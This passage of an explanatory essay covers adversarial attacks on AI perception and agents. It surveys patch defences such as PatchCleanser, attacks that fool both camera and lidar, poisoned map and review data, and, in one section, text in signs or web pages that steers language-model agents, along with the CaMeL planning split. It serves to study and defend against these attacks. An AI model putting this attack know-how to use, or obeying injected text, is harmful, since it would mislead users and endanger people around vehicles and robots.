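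Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models. Thirty of them were trained for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. They labelled 73.1% of ordinary pictures correctly on average, about 8.5 percentage points less than the same or similar designs with normal training. Their average accuracy fell to 46.7% under attack, although the attacker could change each pixel by only about 1.6% of its range.

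A sticker changes fewer pixels, but changes each one much more, so these results don't show how well the models would resist stickers. Developers can train on pictures of stickers instead, but the model may still fail against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

Building larger models helps only moderately. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models under six kinds of disruption, such as random noise, masks and changes of style. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. A pattern computed against one particular model would be a harder test than these.

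### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer for certain pictures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that protects any image classifier against adversarial patches.

Covering a patch removes its effect, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser therefore covers each part of the picture in turn. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a square patch up to 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the area, it uses 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence has two rounds:

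1. The program makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and the classifier labels them. If all the labels agree, the program returns that label.
2. Otherwise, the program takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the label stays the same every time, the program returns it. If no copy passes this test, the program returns the majority label from the first round.

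Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. Most of the 36 copies still show the patch, so their label is "cat". The copy whose mask hides the patch gets the label "dog", and another copy gets "fox" because its mask covers the dog's ears. In the second round, the "dog" copy keeps its label under every extra mask. The "fox" copy fails because one extra mask hides the patch and changes the label to "dog".

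The proof requires that the classifier would label the original picture, without the patch, correctly under every pair of masks. Then the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the right label, so the copies in the first round can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch is in the minority and passes the second round, so the program doesn't fall back on the majority label.

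The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so, unlike the results of most patch detectors, it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

### What the guarantee covers

With PatchCleanser, a classifier labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without it. The guarantee held for 62.1% of the pictures. An attack might succeed on the others that the classifier normally labelled correctly, but the test didn't measure how often.

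The guarantee weakens quickly if the attacker can use larger patches or more of them.

| What the attacker may add | Pictures with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| One square covering 2% of the picture | 62.1% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |
| One square covering 8% | 46.1% |
| One square covering 25% | 20.5% |

Real stickers can be large, and the two paper bars in the test of a 35 mph sign covered about 19% of its surface. Speed limit signs also pose a problem that better masks can't solve. A mask over the first digit hides the difference between 35 and 85, so the classifier can't be right under every mask. PatchCleanser protects classifiers, which label a whole picture, but not the detectors that find objects in a street scene. Its guarantee also doesn't apply to a fake listing or a vase on a book, because there is no patch to cover.

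Checking so many copies takes time. PatchCleanser needed about 0.67 seconds per picture, and a car at 30 mph travels nine metres in that time. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds, but its guarantee covered only 44.3% of pictures. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri score 30 defences on their speed, how well they adapt to new attacks, whether people can understand their decisions, and how much computing they need.

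A more basic difficulty is that developers establish these guarantees on clean test pictures with known labels, while a car doesn't know whether the sign in front of it is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that earlier masking defences can't certify a picture once a patch has changed the model's answer. Their method can, by using up to four masks at once. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches covering 0.5% of the area. Where the attack had changed the original model's answer, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate 35.1% of the time. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, never did. But certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

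*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee for 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, using one round of masking. However, its rule for settling disagreements between the masked copies seems to have a gap. Exactly six masks hide any given patch, so the program accepts a label that appears exactly six times. If an attacker designed the patch to have no effect on a seventh copy, the right label would appear seven times, and the program would return the majority label instead, which could be wrong. The paper's proof that the masks cover the patch doesn't rule this out, so its figure is less secure than PatchCleanser's.

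### Five thermometers

Checking sources against each other can help even when nobody can make any one of them more reliable. Suppose five weather stations report 18, 18, 18, 19 and 22°C. The mean is 19°C and the median, the middle value, is 18°C. If somebody heats the last station's thermometer to 100°C, the mean rises to 34.6°C but the median is still 18°C.

The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as an attacker controls fewer than half the sources. More than half the readings are then honest, so the middle one can't be higher or lower than all the honest ones.

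The attacker may still have some influence within that range. If the honest stations report 18, 18 and 19, an attacker who raises the other two to 22 makes the median 19, which is enough to win a bet that the temperature won't be 18. The median can also discard a correct observation that only one source made. If one of five cars detects a child in the road, the others should not be able to outvote it.

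Taking the median gives no protection when most reports share an origin, because it counts each report as if it were an independent observation. When a car at 40 km/h passed Simon Weckert's cart of 99 phones moving at 4 km/h, the median speed was 4 km/h. Likewise, one strip of tape on a sign can mislead five cars that pass it, and one scammer's post can put the same false phone number on five websites.

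A system should group reports by origin and count each group once. This is difficult because attackers try to make their reports look unrelated, for example by using a separate account for each phone.

### When the camera and lidar are both wrong

Self-driving cars often use sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects its shape, so lidar may still detect an object that the camera misses. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree.

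| When the car brakes | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, a rule that makes one kind of attack harder makes the other easier. A third sensor can make both harder, but only if the attacker can't fool several sensors with the same object.

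Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that one object can fool a camera and a lidar at the same time. They computed small changes to the shape of objects such as a traffic cone, which altered both the camera image and the laser reflections, and 3D-printed the results. In a miniature set-up with real sensors, an object placed at 20 random positions escaped detection by both camera and lidar 85% to 90% of the time. In a simulator, a car running the driving software Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attacker needed full knowledge of the target software, though the objects also fooled other programs that combine camera and lidar data about 75% of the time. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes another object that fools lidar, cameras and radar together.

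An attacker can sometimes make false lidar data agree with a camera image without altering the image. Cameras measure distance poorly, so the attacker can place false lidar points in the direction of a real object but at a different distance, and the image will still show something in that direction. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, this "frustum attack" compromised all eight perception programs tested, including some that combined camera and lidar data.

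Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to camera and lidar recordings. The software detected the false car or pedestrian in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). They edited the data rather than aiming devices at a real car. On the road, an attacker would have to keep both signals aligned on the same spot while the car moved. The rate alone also doesn't show how much the false camera image contributed, since the detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar.

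Sensor fusion offers little protection if the software relies mainly on one sensor and that sensor is wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs by disrupting either the camera or the radar data. Blurring or distorting the camera images severely reduced performance even though the radar data was intact, because the programs relied mainly on the camera.

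It is unclear how these results apply to robotaxis in service. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. It also lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the research.

### Records that keep their history

A stored world model is easier to repair if each record includes who or what made the observation, when and where it was made, and which other records depend on it. If a household robot's map shows that a label came from a single view of a printed word, the robot can give it less weight than a label based on five views of a cup. If a map company finds a fraudulent account, it can review everything that account submitted. If someone corrects the original record, a service that tracks its copies can correct them too, which might have kept the slur over New York out of other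 companies' apps.

Digital signatures can prove which device sent a record and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the record is true. A signed photo of a speed limit sign altered with tape is still misleading, and a signature on the Paris thermometer's data would only have confirmed that the false 22°C reading came from the right instrument.

Records should also expire at a rate that suits what they describe, since a cup moves far more often than a street changes its name. The system can keep an expired record as a suggestion to check before relying on it, rather than deleting it. The robot could still go to the cup's last known position, which saves searching, but look again before picking anything up.

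### Reading a sign without obeying it

A robot can read a sign without treating its text as a command. Its software can record "a sign ahead reads 'Proceed'" as an observation, just as it would record "a pedestrian is crossing", and leave the user's instruction unchanged. The planner then determines what the sign's presence implies.

Language models don't reliably make this distinction when told to, as the tests with printed notes showed. A stronger approach is to separate planning from reading untrusted material. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system for software agents in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted material but can't take actions or change the plan. Text on a web page can supply a value, such as a price, but can't add a step to the plan.

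This separation doesn't help if the value itself is false. An agent that correctly treats a scammer's phone number as data may still give it to the user. For actions that are hard to undo, the system needs confirmation from another source, such as the user. A shopping agent's prompt, such as "Buy this kettle for $40?", is little help unless it also shows the shop's web address and how long the shop has existed.

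Whether an agent should ask the user before buying depends on what is at stake. If there is a 2% chance that it has picked a fake shop, the expected loss is $4 on a $200 purchase and 10 cents on a $5 one. Interrupting the user is probably worthwhile for the first but not the second. Users who had to approve every purchase would soon stop reading the requests.

Machines can also gather more evidence themselves. In their survey of security for AI systems with bodies, Ma and colleagues observe that such systems often act forcefully when uncertain instead of slowing down, looking again or handing over the decision. EnvTrap's safety module checks the predicted consequences of an action before the robot moves. A robot arm can usually pause safely, but a car that stops on a motorway to re-examine a sign may cause a crash.

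### When does an attack pay?

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worthwhile if

*pG* > *C* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost, *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose someone considers heating a weather sensor to win a bet worth $21,400, about as much as the largest reported win in the Paris case. They expect a 50% chance of success, costs of $200, and a 5% chance of a penalty equivalent to $150,000. The expected gain is $10,700 and the expected cost is $7,700, which leaves an expected net gain of $3,000.

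The betting site could make the attack unprofitable without protecting the sensor. If it used the median reading from three stations, the attacker would have to heat two of them. That might halve the chance of success and double the chance of being caught. The expected gain would then fall to $5,350, and the expected cost would rise to more than $15,000. Limiting winnings to $5,000 would also make the original attack unprofitable, because the expected gain would be $2,500.

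The cost per target matters as much as the total cost. A fraudster can reuse one mailbox for dozens of listings, and a computed pattern that took weeks to design costs little per car if it works on a million cars. The inequality is less useful when attackers don't want money. The activists who put cones on robotaxis gained publicity, and getting caught might have brought them more.

A company has less reason to prevent false answers when it doesn't pay for the harm they cause. Both Google and OpenAI declined to treat the planted support numbers as a security flaw.

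### Gaming a measure or improving what it measures

Many people who try to influence an AI system are not criminals. They simply learn what it rewards. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters model this as a game. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features from *x* to whatever *x*′ maximises

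*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the value of the result they get and *c* is the cost of the change. The designer tries to choose a rule that still gives the right answers after everyone has responded to it.

For example, suppose a business directory gives a "trusted" badge to locksmiths with at least 20 reviews. The badge is worth $300 to a locksmith and a fake review costs $10, so nobody will buy more than 30 fakes. A new locksmith with no customers can get the badge for $200. If the directory expects this, it can require 50 reviews, and then only a locksmith with at least 20 real ones can get the badge without spending more than it is worth.

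The new rule separates the same two groups as before, but an honest locksmith with 25 real reviews now has to buy 25 fake ones or lose the badge. Raising a threshold to keep out cheats can therefore exclude people who refuse to cheat.

A measure works better when the cheapest way to score well on it is to do what the designer wants. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school admits children partly by the number of books in their home, so parents could buy books that nobody reads. The officials in Xi'an could improve their air-quality reading by reducing pollution or by stuffing cotton into the sampler, and cotton was far cheaper. If the directory accepted reviews only from customers with a verified payment for a completed job, serving more customers might become cheaper than faking them.

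Designing such a measure requires knowing which features cause good results and which only accompany them. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that finding rules to encourage real improvement requires solving this causal problem. A model that only predicts well on past data may reward people for owning books rather than for reading them.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and take measures against attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing,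 and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

The article sets no maximum attack success rate and requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions also don't cover many of the systems that people have deceived. An assistant that recommends a fake shop would probably not count as high-risk. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle legislation, and future rules under that legislation must take the Act's requirements into account.

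UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system. They must assess risks, reduce them, test whether the measures work, and monitor vehicles for attacks after sale. An authority must approve this system before it approves a vehicle type. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation's list of threats includes a Sybil attack with invented vehicles and a magnet that falsifies a gearbox sensor's readings, but it doesn't mention altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and tape on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. A regulator could still argue that the tape attacks the car through its camera, much as Chinese courts decided that cotton in an air sampler interfered with a computer system.

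### Don't people fall for the same tricks?

Mobileye responded to McAfee's test by saying that the tape could fool a human driver too. This is a fair objection to some of the research. People follow false diversion signs, call scammers and believe fake reviews, so it would be unreasonable to expect a machine never to be fooled. If an automated car misreads altered signs less often than people do, it may be safer than a human driver even though it can be attacked.

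But people and models often fail on different things. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures that made pairs of adversarially trained models disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. Another 17 robust models matched them 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers designed the pictures to be contentious, so these are not everyday error rates, but the results suggest that even a model trained to resist attacks can make mistakes that most people would not.

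Copies of an AI model also share its weaknesses. A trick that fools 1% of human drivers will fool about ten out of 1,000, but a trick that fools one car model in 100 may fool nearly all 1,000 cars of that model. Testing a trick on one human driver doesn't show how all the others will react, whereas an attacker can buy one of these cars, try patterns on it in private until one works, and then use that pattern against the rest.

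Sharing software also helps defenders, because a manufacturer can correct every copy with one update, which is impossible with human drivers. This works only if someone notices the attack and the manufacturer can fix the flaw it exploits. Ma and colleagues warn that changes to the surroundings can keep working across different models and after software updates.

Using different models can limit the damage. In the test of four production cars, the two successful attacks fooled the same car and none of the others. A robotaxi company could run two independently developed sign readers and compare their answers, but it would have to pay to develop and test both. The two readers might still share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same pictures.
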